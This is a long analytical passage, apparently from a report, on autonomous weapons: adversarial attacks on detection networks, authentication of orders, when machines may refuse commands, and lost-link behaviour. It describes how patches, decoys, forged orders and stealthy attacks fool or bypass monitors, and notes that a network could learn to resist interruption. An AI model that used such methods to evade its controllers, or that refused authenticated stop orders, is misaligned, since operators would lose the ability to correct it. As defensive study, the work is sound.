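Simple tricks sometimes did more damage than sophisticated attacks. Lowering the sampling rate of voice recordings cut a speaker-identification network's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while an adversarial attack cut it only to 70%. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription.

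RAND tested only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later work. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. Depending on the detector, patches inserted into images by software produced a false object in 65% to 77% of cases, and the photographed patches in 17% to 38%. The detectors reported the object the attacker had chosen in only 2% to 11% of the photographs. The photographed patches were less effective partly because they were smaller, typically filling about 2% of the image, compared with 5% to 25% for the inserted ones.

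An enemy who only wants to waste the boats' time may not care which false object they see, and can use an ordinary decoy without knowing anything about the network. A motorised raft with a radar reflector could draw a boat out of line, and it might deceive a human lookout too. Zhang and colleagues note that enough false detections can overwhelm the staff who review them, until they have to ignore the system.

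Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested small robot cars steered by a neural network using a single camera. They ran each attack ten times, with the car driving normally for five seconds and under attack for eight. False lane lines projected onto the track shifted the steering by 0.27 on the car's control scale, compared with 0.72 when the team overwrote the steering commands directly. The false lines hardly changed processing speed, so monitoring the computer's workload would not have detected them.

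Those lines were the only attack in the tests that came from outside the car, through its camera. The others ran in the car's own software, so an intruder would already need access to it. The cars drove at 1 to 2 metres a second under controlled lighting and had no defences, so the results show how an unprotected vehicle reacts but not how often a protected one would be deceived.

### Training against attacks

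Robust training exposes the network to deception before the enemy does. The algorithm that sets the weights w looks for

min over w of the average of [ max over δ of error(f_w(s + δ), a*) ],

where s is the reading, a* is the correct answer and δ is any change within a set size. For every example, a search first finds the change that does the most harm, and training then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway. If the search takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much. The finished network runs as fast as before, but it is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered readings, because it has to ignore small differences that are sometimes real.

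Training a detector on attacked images can work well against an attack the designers know about. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and a detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining it on images with the reflectors brought the score back to 56. For patches designed to fool camera-based detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that training existing defences on a large new set of attacked images improved their detection scores by an average of 15.09%.

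New attacks are harder to guard against, as research on the board game Go showed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. Human experts could use the same method against other Go programs. The weakness remained even after KataGo's developers trained it against the attack.

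*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the losing positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defence. Go is an easy setting for a defender, since the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board.

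An enemy in the harbour would not get millions of practice games against the real boats, but it could practise in a simulator using weights copied from one captured boat. Investigators were able to read the memory of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, which was unencrypted. Because all six boats carry the same frozen network, a manoeuvre that draws one out of position would work on the others until the navy noticed and retrained them. Encrypting the weights and erasing them on capture would slow an enemy down.

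Swapping networks is another way to make a stolen copy less useful, but it also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues split their training data three ways to train spare networks that the enemy hadn't seen. When the attacker had no inside knowledge, the spares were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels of each image weakened attacks much more, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

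### GARD's published results

DARPA set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences mostly worked against one attack method each. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek says that GARD built "state-of-the-art defenses" and handed some of them to the Pentagon's chief AI office, but he gives no figures. DARPA's *GARD* lists public tools, including the APRICOT photographs and a test platform called Armory, but gives no success rates for the defences.

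The closest thing to a result comes from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, in which a detector searched simulated overhead images for objects and was scored from 0 to 1. An adversarial patch cut the score from 0.60 to 0.04 and raised the number of false objects from 3.6 to 54.1 per image. When the detector used depth measurements as well as camera images, its score fell from 0.58 to 0.19 under attack. Both results come from only 15 images, and the patches were digital, which makes an attack look stronger than it would be with printed patches.

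The same tables show that a weak defence can make a detector slightly worse. The defence apparently compressed each image before detection to blur the attacker's pattern. In a trial on 20 images, the detector scored 0.65 without the defence and 0.59 with it, and a milder attack cut those scores to 0.43 and 0.40. The defended detector reported about half as many false objects, but when there was no attack, it missed 43% of the real ones, compared with 29% without the defence. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 99% of the time with or without a defence. These defences are starting points for other researchers to improve on, and GARD's best defences may do far better.

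### Comparing independent sensors

A printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on radar, so an enemy who must deceive both has a harder job. Suppose a boat's camera recognises 80% of real intruders and its radar 90%, each mistakes 10% of harmless vessels for intruders, and their errors are independent. If the boat treats a vessel as an intruder only when both sensors identify it as one, it recognises 72% of real intruders and misjudges 1% of harmless vessels. If either sensor is enough, it recognises 98% of real intruders and misjudges 19% of harmless vessels.

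The boat can use different rules for different actions. It can slow down when either sensor reports a vessel ahead, and ask the operator for permission to fire only when both report an intruder. A decoy that fools one sensor would then delay the boat without drawing fire.

Sensors can still fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep one continuous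 track for each object, even when its label changes. A harbour boat should likewise brake for a contact whose label keeps changing.

They also suggest running the detector on each image at several sizes, since a patch rarely fools it at all of them. This slows detection. If one pass takes 40 milliseconds, three take 120, which is too long for a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds. The designers would need a faster computer, a slower boat or fewer checks.

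### Declining to decide

A system abstains when it reports uncertainty instead of an answer and leaves the decision to a person or a cautious default. The simplest way to do this is to set a minimum confidence for each label. But Braunegg and colleagues found that detectors were about as confident in false objects produced by patches as in their other detections, so raising the minimum would remove true detections along with false ones.

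Looking for the patch itself was more promising. A printed pattern has to be bold to keep working as the angle and light change, so it stands out from ordinary scenery. Braunegg and colleagues could flag many patches as unusual without training on examples of the attack. A separate detector trained on artificial examples was precise, but they doubt it would recognise new kinds of patch.

Abstaining moves the work to the operator. If 400 vessels pass in a day and the boats refer 5% of them, the operator gets 20 extra decisions, which is manageable. An enemy with cheap decoys could turn that into hundreds. It also matters what the system does by default while the operator is busy. Holding fire is a safe default for a gun, but if a boat stops for every odd-looking contact, an enemy can hold it in place with a painted board. The software would also flag a new ferry with an unfamiliar outline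 as readily as an attack.

### Outside the laboratory

RAND concluded that attacks to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. This conclusion is well supported for the case RAND studied, an aircraft searching for a vehicle from a distance. Research on cars gives some further support. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which attacks that fooled the detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the driving system's overall behavior, because tracking and planning compensated for the errors. But they also cite a study in which patterns on the road surface made cars leave their lane faster than a driver could react.

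The conclusion is weaker for the harbour, where boats pass other vessels at a few tens of metres, within the range at which RAND's patches worked. It also does not cover decoys, which the study left out, or false satellite signals, which ships have already encountered at sea.

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes its later programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the resulting risks are "largely unknown". Because this describes a lack of testing, a buyer can't take it as evidence that fielded systems are safe. Cooper's (2024) *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* reports that the US, Britain and Australia tested robotic vehicles against simulated jamming, optical interference and navigation attacks in late 2023, but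 it gives no outcomes.

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to supply the tests. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025) describes a 24-month programme in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the ground vehicle has cameras and lidar, the aircraft has ordinary and thermal cameras, and the team must consider effects on several sensors. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the first nine-month round includes four exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract to develop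 attack techniques and assessment tools. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

Until it does, the harbour navy has more reason to spend first on an independent position source and on handling decoys than on defending against patches. It can check its own exposure to patches cheaply by photographing printed ones from its boats, at the distances and in the weather in which the boats operate.

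## Rejecting forged orders while obeying real ones

A boat with an accurate position can still obey a forged order. Guarding against this seems to make a weapon harder to command, because a forged order can look exactly like a real one. A boat that resists forgeries must therefore refuse some orders on suspicion, including real ones from its own operator.

In *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an essay that was not peer reviewed, Lodwich (2016) measures a system's autonomy by how well it resists outside attempts to control it. By that measure, the most autonomous boat would obey nobody, not even its own navy. But Lodwich allows for a long "access key" that lets chosen outsiders in, which removes most of the conflict between rejecting forged orders and obeying real ones.

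### Checking the sender

Authentication means checking, usually by cryptography, that a message comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it. In a common method, the console ashore and the boat share a key k. With each order m, the console sends a serial number n and a tag

t = MAC(k, m, n).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a standard calculation that combines the key and the message into a short string of bits called a tag. The boat repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It obeys only if the two tags match and the serial number is higher than that of the last order it accepted. Without the serial number, an enemy could record a genuine "return to port" order and replay it the next night.

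A forger can copy the wording of an order perfectly but has to guess the tag. With a tag of only 32 bits, an enemy making a hundred guesses a second would need more than a year on average to get one forged order accepted. With 128 bits, guessing is hopeless. The system can refuse any order with a wrong tag without refusing real ones, because an undamaged order from the console always carries the right tag. The check verifies only the sender, so "stop" and "attack the ferry" pass equally well if the key is right.

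Leaving the link unprotected could also stop the boat from obeying genuine commands. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* describes an experiment in which Australian researchers attacked a replica of a US Army ground robot by intercepting its data traffic. The robot stopped responding to genuine commands because the attackers' data overwrote them. Authentication therefore makes a weapon more controllable as long as the keys are safe.

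### Damaged messages, stolen keys and impostors

Radio interference can corrupt a genuine order in transit. Suppose an order is 172 bits long, its tag adds 128, and jamming flips one bit in every thousand. All 300 bits then arrive intact about 74% of the time. The boat must reject the order the rest of the time, because one wrong bit makes the tag check fail and the boat cannot tell damage from tampering.

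Sending each order several times solves most of this. With six copies, at least one arrives intact 99.97% of the time, which meets the requirement that each boat acknowledge 999 of 1,000 genuine orders. Five copies fall just short. On a slow link of 9,600 bits a second, six copies take 0.19 seconds, well within the half second allowed. Jamming often comes in bursts that would spoil several copies together, so the console should spread them over time or over several frequencies.

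A stolen key is more serious. If all six boats share one key and the enemy captures a boat and extracts the key, the enemy can command the other five. If each boat has its own key, the enemy gains control of only the captured boat, but an order to the whole group then needs a separate message for each boat. On the same slow link, sending six copies to each of the six boats takes 1.1 seconds.

With digital signatures, the boat doesn't need to store a secret. The console signs each order with a private key kept on shore, and the boat checks the signature with a public key that cannot produce one. But common signatures are 512 bits long, so the order grows to 684 bits and arrives intact only half the time. The console would need to send ten copies, which would take 0.71 seconds and miss the deadline. Here, protection against forgery does reduce the operator's control somewhat. A faster link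 would recover much of the lost time, as would an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that the receiver can repair small errors.

If keys are replaced after a suspected theft, a boat that is out of contact during the change will reject its own operator when contact resumes. The designers could let boats accept the old key for stop orders only. An enemy holding that key could then halt the boat but not make it attack.

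A key doesn't protect against an impostor at a genuine console or an authorised operator who has turned against the navy, because an order from either carries a correct tag. The navy can require a second officer to approve an attack, but if that officer is away from the desk 5% of the time, one genuine attack order in twenty has to wait.

### The cost of judging an order by its content

When the sender's key can't prove that an order is genuine, the boat can still run a plausibility check, which tests whether the order makes sense in context, whoever sent it. The boat might refuse an order to fire towards the ferry berths, or a recall that arrives just as an intruder approaches.

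Suppose the boats receive 10,000 orders, of which 10 are forged. The check catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly refuses 2% of genuine orders.

| | Genuine orders | Forged orders |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 9,990 | 10 |
| Obeyed | About 9,790 | 0 or 1 |
| Refused | About 200 | 9 or 10 |

The check refuses 95% of forged orders and only 2% of genuine ones. But genuine orders are so much more common that about 21 of every 22 refusals block an order from the real operator. For half of the refusals to be correct, the check could wrongly refuse only about one genuine order in a thousand.

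By itself, this check would not meet two of the navy's requirements. It accepts 980 of 1,000 genuine orders, but the navy needs 999. It would also accept about 500 of 10,000 forged orders, and the navy allows none.

The Australian researchers' attack detector has similar error rates. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, it prevented 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate below 2%. If ten of 10,000 network traffic samples contained an attack, a 2% rate would produce about 200 false alarms alongside ten correct ones. The detector also takes "seconds" to shut an attack down, and a harbour boat at full speed travels 45 metres in three seconds.

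Placing authentication before the plausibility check makes the imbalance worse, because forgeries then reach the check only if the enemy has a key or a console. If the chance of that is 1%, the check refuses about 2,100 genuine orders for each forgery it stops. If the operator can confirm each refused order in ten seconds, those refusals add nearly six hours of delay in total. That much delay may be justified to stop a forged attack on a ferry, but it is not justified to stop a forged change of speed.

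A plausibility check rejects genuine emergency recalls more often than its average rate of false rejection suggests. Engineers usually build the check from records of ordinary orders, but a recall contradicts the mission, may come from a backup console in the middle of the night, and goes to every boat at once. Suppose 20 of the 9,990 genuine orders are emergency recalls. The check could reject 8 of them (40%) and 192 of the other 9,970 orders, and the supplier could still truthfully tell the navy that the overall rate of false rejection is about 2%.

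Some suspicion of recalls is also justified. If half of the ten forgeries are recalls, the boats receive 25 recalls, of which 20 are genuine. A recall is then 80% likely to be genuine, compared with 99.95% for any other order. Whether 80% is high enough to obey a recall depends on how much harm would come from obeying a forged one compared with rejecting a genuine one.

### A different threshold for each order

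Let p be the probability that an order is genuine, L the loss from obeying a forgery and G the loss from ignoring a real order. Obeying costs (1 − p)L on average, and refusing costs pG. The boat should obey when

(1 − p)L < pG, or p > L/(G + L).

With invented losses, the rule gives very different thresholds.

| Order | Loss from obeying a forgery (L) | Loss from ignoring a real order (G) | Obey if the order is at least this likely to be genuine |
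|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or hold fire | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Return to port | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Attack | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Switch off the safety monitor | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

A recall that is 80% likely to be genuine is well above its threshold, but an attack order may fall below its own threshold even when it probably comes from the operator. If the boats receive 100 genuine attack orders and 2 forged ones, each is about 98% likely to be genuine, and the boat should ask for confirmation. Suppose the real operator confirms 99% of the time and a forger succeeds in confirming 10% of the time. A confirmed order is then 99.8% likely to be genuine, and the boat can obey.

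The losses can change during a patrol. If an intruder carrying explosives is heading for a ferry, the loss from ignoring a genuine attack order might rise from 1 to 500, which lowers the threshold from 99% to 17%. If the software made this adjustment itself, an enemy could exploit it by sending a decoy towards the ferry and then a forged order to attack something else. It is safer for the commander to set the thresholds before the patrol and to require an authenticated order to change them.

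An enemy could also exploit the low threshold for stopping. At 5%, the boats should obey a stop order even if 20 forged ones arrive for every real one. If operators send five genuine stop orders a day, the enemy could add almost a hundred and the boats would obey them all. With each halt lasting three minutes, the group would lose about five of its 144 boat-hours a day. The enemy would do more damage by waiting to send a single forged stop just as an intruder passes. The loss from obeying that order might be 60, which raises the threshold to 75%.

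Sending more forgeries would harm the operator in another way. If the enemy sent 200 a day, any one stop order would be only 2.4% likely to be genuine. Under the rule, the boats would then ignore stop orders, including the operator's.

The navy can avoid this by applying the low threshold only to an order's content, not to its sender. A stop order would need a valid tag, which an enemy can't guess, but no plausibility check. An attack order would need a valid tag, a plausibility check and a second officer. The navy could also use a separate key for stopping and give it to the harbour master and the crew of the pilot launch. If either lost it, an enemy who obtained it could halt the boats but not aim them. A halted boat should hold its place with its radar on, so that a false stop does less harm.

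### Ending a flight on a test range

Test ranges have long used weapons that a safety officer can stop by radio. A flight termination system ends the flight of a missile or drone that strays, for example by cutting its engine, breaking it up or forcing it out of controlled flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets out the rules for US ranges.

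The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take almost 3,000 in a row without a failure. The standard instead accepts compliance with its rules on design, component tests and checks before flight, so the figure is not based on a record of successful terminations.

Its rules on failure treat a missed termination as worse than a false one, as the threshold rule does when G is much larger than L. No single failure may prevent the system from working while the range is responsible for safety, but one may set it off by accident if this does not endanger people and the organisation flying the vehicle formally accepts the risk to its mission. A false termination is still a serious loss, because the standard makes every termination irrevocable.

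To prevent accidents, the receiver accepts "terminate" only after a valid "arm" command. The older type of receiver recognises both commands by combinations of audio tones and must not respond to any other combination, to noise or to having its power switched on and off. This protects well against accidental activation, but an enemy who learned the sequence could copy it. Newer receivers use digital messages, may miss no more than one message in 10,000, and must act within a thousandth of a second of receiving a complete command.

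Several of these rules would suit the harbour boats. On remotely piloted vehicles with an autopilot, the termination system is independent of the ordinary command link, takes priority over it, and must keep working if that link develops a fault. A learned controller that ignored its orders therefore could not block termination. The range's safety staff operate the termination controls, so the decision to end a flight does not rest with people who want the test to continue.

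The reliability figure is harder to apply to combat. Ranges assign the radio frequencies and know which transmitters are nearby, and the standard requires receivers to reject an interfering signal only if it has less than 80% of the intended signal's power. An enemy could transmit much more strongly. An enemy could also use a self-destruct command to destroy the whole group, so a reversible halt is usually the better stop order in combat.

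### Nuclear weapons and the two ways to fail

Nuclear weapons pose the same problem, but either error could cause far higher losses. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Specialists call this the "always/never" problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff once argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important.

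A permissive action link is a lock on the weapon itself. As War on the Rocks explains, someone has to enter the correct code before the warhead will arm. The link is a form of authentication because it tests whether a person has received the code, not whether the order is wise. Some early versions used a single four-digit code, which gave an intruder a one in 10,000 chance of being right with a single guess. A lock that shut permanently after ten wrong codes would limit the intruder's overall chance to one in 1,000, but a nervous crew or a saboteur could then disable the weapon by entering ten wrong codes.

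The "always" side, obeying real orders, needs its own measure. US Strategic Command measures the probability that crews receive a valid order and perform every action needed to use the weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The tests run from sending the message to releasing the weapon. A high score shows that genuine orders get through, but finding out whether the crews or the locks would reject a false order takes separate trials with false orders.

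Planners can make up for a strict lock by assigning more weapons. If three weapons each have a 10% chance of missing a genuine order, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 times, provided the failures are independent. The harbour navy can do the same with attack orders, because a second boat can act if the first refuses. Extra boats don't help with stop orders, because a single boat that ignores "stop" endangers the pilot launch even if the other five obey. If each of the six boats obeys 99% of stop orders, and their failures are also independent, all six will obey the same order only about 94% of the time.

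Locks also help less once fighting has begun. War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, so the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. It also argues that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility needed in war. On a smaller scale, a harbour navy that handed out attack keys freely during a busy night would have to recover or cancel them all in the morning.

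### Checking drone commands as they arrive

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) describe DATUM (Dynamically Assured Typed Universal Messaging) in *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*. They built it for MAVLink, the most common message format between small drones and their ground stations. It is designed to stop what they call stealthy attacks, in which someone such as a disgruntled employee uses a genuine console to send commands that the format allows but that harm the drone.

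Engineers specify the order in which messages may arrive and the values they may contain. DATUM turns these rules into a program that checks every message on its way to the autopilot. For example, when the ground station announces a flight plan of N waypoints, the drone should receive exactly N, in order. A drone running ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, once accepted fewer. Waypoints from an earlier failed upload were still in its memory, and partway through the mission it began following the old plan. Nobody had attacked the drone, but an attacker could cause the same failure deliberately.

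A second rule covers settings that are dangerous only in combination. PX4, another autopilot program, lets the ground station raise a drone's maximum pitch rate (how fast it may tilt forwards or backwards) to 1,800 degrees a second. Yet a rate of 221, just above the default limit of 220, caused a crash when two related settings were high. DATUM can refuse the change if a formula combining the settings shows that it is unsafe.

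The parachute rule shows how such a check can go wrong. ArduPilot's documentation says the drone should release its parachute only under certain conditions, including being above a minimum altitude and not climbing, but the program doesn't enforce these conditions. Amorim and colleagues state the altitude condition correctly in words, but their printed formula reverses it, permitting release only at or below the minimum. This is probably a typing error in the paper. A monitor using this formula would block the parachute at every safe height and allow it where it had no time to open.

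In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. The attacker's commands are well formed and authenticated, and could bypass DATUM by taking another route through the drone's computer. The team therefore isolated the network software from the autopilot using seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs apart. DATUM detected all three attacks they tried, which exploited the flight-plan, settings and parachute weaknesses.

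These tests took place in simulation and covered only attacks for which the team had written rules. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate commands DATUM refused, which a buyer would need to know as much as the detection rate. The team concede that their rules can block a skilled operator, who might deliberately break the parachute conditions to slow a drone before a head-on crash. Engineers can loosen the rules for experienced crews, but the looser rules would also apply to an impostor at an experienced crew's console.

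Unlike the 2% check in the earlier example, DATUM applies fixed rules, so it refuses the same order every time the same conditions hold, and sending the order again doesn't help. But operators can read the rules beforehand and practise within them, which they can't do with a check that refuses unpredictably.

Checks of this kind add little delay. In the first DATUM tests, checking added 27 to 37 millionths of a second to each message, while a real radio link takes two to five thousandths. In *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) report that a successor called Platum has about a quarter of DATUM's total delay. Some of that gain may come from the hardware, because the DATUM figure they use is identical to one measured in 2025 on a different computer. Platum forwards a command only if the monitor accepts it. It also checks that the rules leave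 no dead ends or ambiguous branches, but a rule with a reversed altitude condition would pass those checks.

Checks can take much longer at the last step, where commands pass from the control software to the motors. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, ran such checks in a protected part of the processor that malicious code in the ordinary software could not reach. Their small rover had to issue four motor commands every 200 milliseconds, but the control program took 261 milliseconds when all four were checked. Genuine commands would have missed their deadline, so the system checks two of the four, chosen at random each time.

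A single false command then escapes checking half the time, but ten in successive cycles all escape only about once in 1,000 attempts. Random checking therefore suits steering, where one wrong command lasts a fraction of a second, but not a gun, because a single false command can fire it. Hasan and Mohan let designers make some commands more likely to be checked, and on the harbour boats the software should check every firing command and a random sample of the rest.

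### Whether a weapon should be able to refuse

All of these checks make a machine refuse some orders. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a useful machine needs this ability. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog should stay where it is when a blind person tells it to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. They would require the machine to give reasons for every refusal, and would let people override some refusals by proving their authority and accepting liability.

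In their list, whether a person may overrule a machine's refusal depends on who bears the harm. A person may overrule a refusal made for that person's own safety, but not one that protects bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. If the machine refuses in order to protect itself, people may overrule it only in an emergency. They may overrule a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds if they take responsibility for the result.

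The list does not transfer well to weapons. An attack order is meant to harm someone other than the operator, so if operators could never override a refusal that protects others, the boats could reject every attack. The rule on legal objections is too permissive, because an operator could make a boat carry out an unlawful attack by accepting liability. Liability would not deter an impostor, and an enemy can forge the override order too.

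Supporters of strict obedience can point out that a commander is answerable for what a weapon does and needs to predict it. A network that decides for itself which orders to obey adds another opaque judgment between the commander and the result, and an enemy can learn to trigger its refusals. President Trump's memo of June 2026 supports this view by calling for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Refusal could also hide a fault in training, since a network that scores lower when interrupted may learn to reject interruptions.

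The argument against strict obedience is that it makes a weapon only as trustworthy as whoever controls the console. Military law in many countries requires soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, and a boat that obeys every order removes that safeguard. The harbour boats can already refuse in a limited way, because the interlock stops them from firing towards the pilot launch whatever the operator orders. Few people would call that disobedience, since the navy chose the limit in advance and can inspect it.

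The dispute is therefore mostly about refusals that rest on the machine's own judgment. Slavkovik and colleagues describe machines that refuse orders on a fixed list, machines that reason about an order when it crosses some threshold, and machines that learn from experience when to consider refusing. They regard the fixed list as simple but not very robust. Simplicity matters more in a weapon than they allow, because testers can try every entry on the list and operators can memorise it. Learned refusal would bring back the problem of the 82,436 weights.

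Whether an order increases or reduces the use of force also matters. If a boat wrongly refuses to attack, the operator can confirm the order or send another boat, but there may be no time to do either if it wrongly refuses to stop. A sensible rule for the harbour would let the boats refuse orders that increase the use of force, but only on grounds fixed in advance, and would never let them refuse an authenticated order to stop or hold fire.

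Giving reasons for a refusal also carries a risk. A message such as "Refused: target is within 50 metres of the pilot launch" helps a genuine operator correct a mistake, but an impostor can use it to work out what to change in the next attempt. The boat could send the full explanation to a second console, where another officer would see both the order and the reason for refusing it.

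## Deciding what the system does when the link is lost

An authenticated stop order is useless if it never arrives. When an enemy jams the command link, each harbour boat has to follow instructions it received beforehand. Engineers call this its lost-link behaviour.

Jamming pushes designers towards autonomy because an enemy can't stop a weapon by jamming its command link if it doesn't need one. But without a link, its own side can't recall it either. The US advocacy group ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, and argues that the risk of unintended attacks is highest in the same conditions. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. That delay could help an operator whose link works, but it wouldn't let anyone stop a weapon whose link is jammed.

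### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best-documented example is the small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target through video goggles. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that, by his own count, 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and unannounced jamming by the team's own side brought down about 3% more. Even without jamming, the radio link often failed near the ground, so pilots would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carried it there.

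Those drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation and couldn't really hover, so they could not return home or wait for the signal to come back. A drone that lost its link could only crash or keep going, and terminal guidance makes it useful to keep going.

The operator flies the drone towards the target, selects it in the video and presses a button. Software on the drone follows the target from one image to the next and steers towards it. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a version that works from up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone, and so can call off an attack while the link works, but nobody can intervene once it fails. A ground-attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 72 seconds to cover 2 kilometres, and in that time an ambulance could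 pull up beside the target.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a drone locks on to its target and continues after losing its signal. One video can't show how often this works. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. These figures call for caution because some of the manufacturers CSIS interviewed sell the technology. Ukrainian forces also expect such a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which is easier than hitting an exact point.

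Jajcay's figures suggest a smaller gain from defeating jamming alone. If his team had lost no drones to enemy jamming, and the sorties saved had succeeded as often as the others, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. That is optimistic for terminal guidance, which can't save a drone jammed before its pilot has marked a target. The rest of the improvement CSIS describes would have to come from things like fewer pilot errors and fewer misses near the ground. His figures cover only one team, and counting the missions it had to decline lowers its success rate to between 20% and 30%.

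The technology has spread since he left. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that large numbers of FPV drones began receiving it in 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres. This count shows heavy use, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of drones that missed. According to *The Fourth Law*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a manufacturer predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar systems within six to nine months. No public count appears to confirm this.

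ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* treats terminal guidance and target locking as specific, predictable tasks that need little computing power. A drone that follows an object its pilot has marked is carrying out a person's decision. The official account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes software that also identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach. Losing the link matters more with this kind of software, because it may be choosing the object as well as following it.

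Some drones cope with jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries their orders. Jammers can't interrupt this link, so the operator can still call off an attack. But Jajcay notes that the cable can snag, makes it hard to circle a target, and roughly doubles the price of a drone with a 10-kilometre range. Ferries would also soon cut the cable in a harbour.

### Six lost-link behaviours

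The harbour boats have more choices than an FPV drone, because they can stop and usually know where they are.

| Behaviour | What it protects | How an enemy could exploit it | Missions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The boat | Jam the link to clear the harbour mouth, or follow the boat home | Reconnaissance and patrols with a safe route back |
| Hold position | Nearby traffic, which can predict where the boat will be | Pin the boat down, then board or sink it | Patrols with short signal gaps and room to wait |
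| Disarm | People near the boat | Jam the link and pass without being fired at | Armed patrols among friendly or civilian vessels |
| Destroy itself | Keys, network weights and other secrets | Destroy a whole group with one jammer | Expendable weapons far from friendly forces and civilians |
| Finish the assigned task | The mission | Prevent a recall, then lure the weapon to a decoy | Short attacks on a target that a person has just chosen |
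| Continue freely | The mission during long periods of jamming | Cut off the operator, then deceive the sensors | Unarmed searches, or areas known to be empty of friends and civilians |

StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) describes jammed drones that land or return to their launch point, depending on how their owners programmed them. To return, a drone needs a reliable position fix, and an enemy who jams the command link may also be interfering with satellite signals. An uncrewed boat that returns without a working radio also can't identify itself, so its own side may mistake it for an intruder.

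Self-destruction is the hardest choice to justify for the harbour boats. It keeps a captured boat's secrets from the enemy, but encryption already makes them harder to extract, and an explosion could injure people on a passing ferry. A boat that erases its keys and holds its position would protect most of those secrets.

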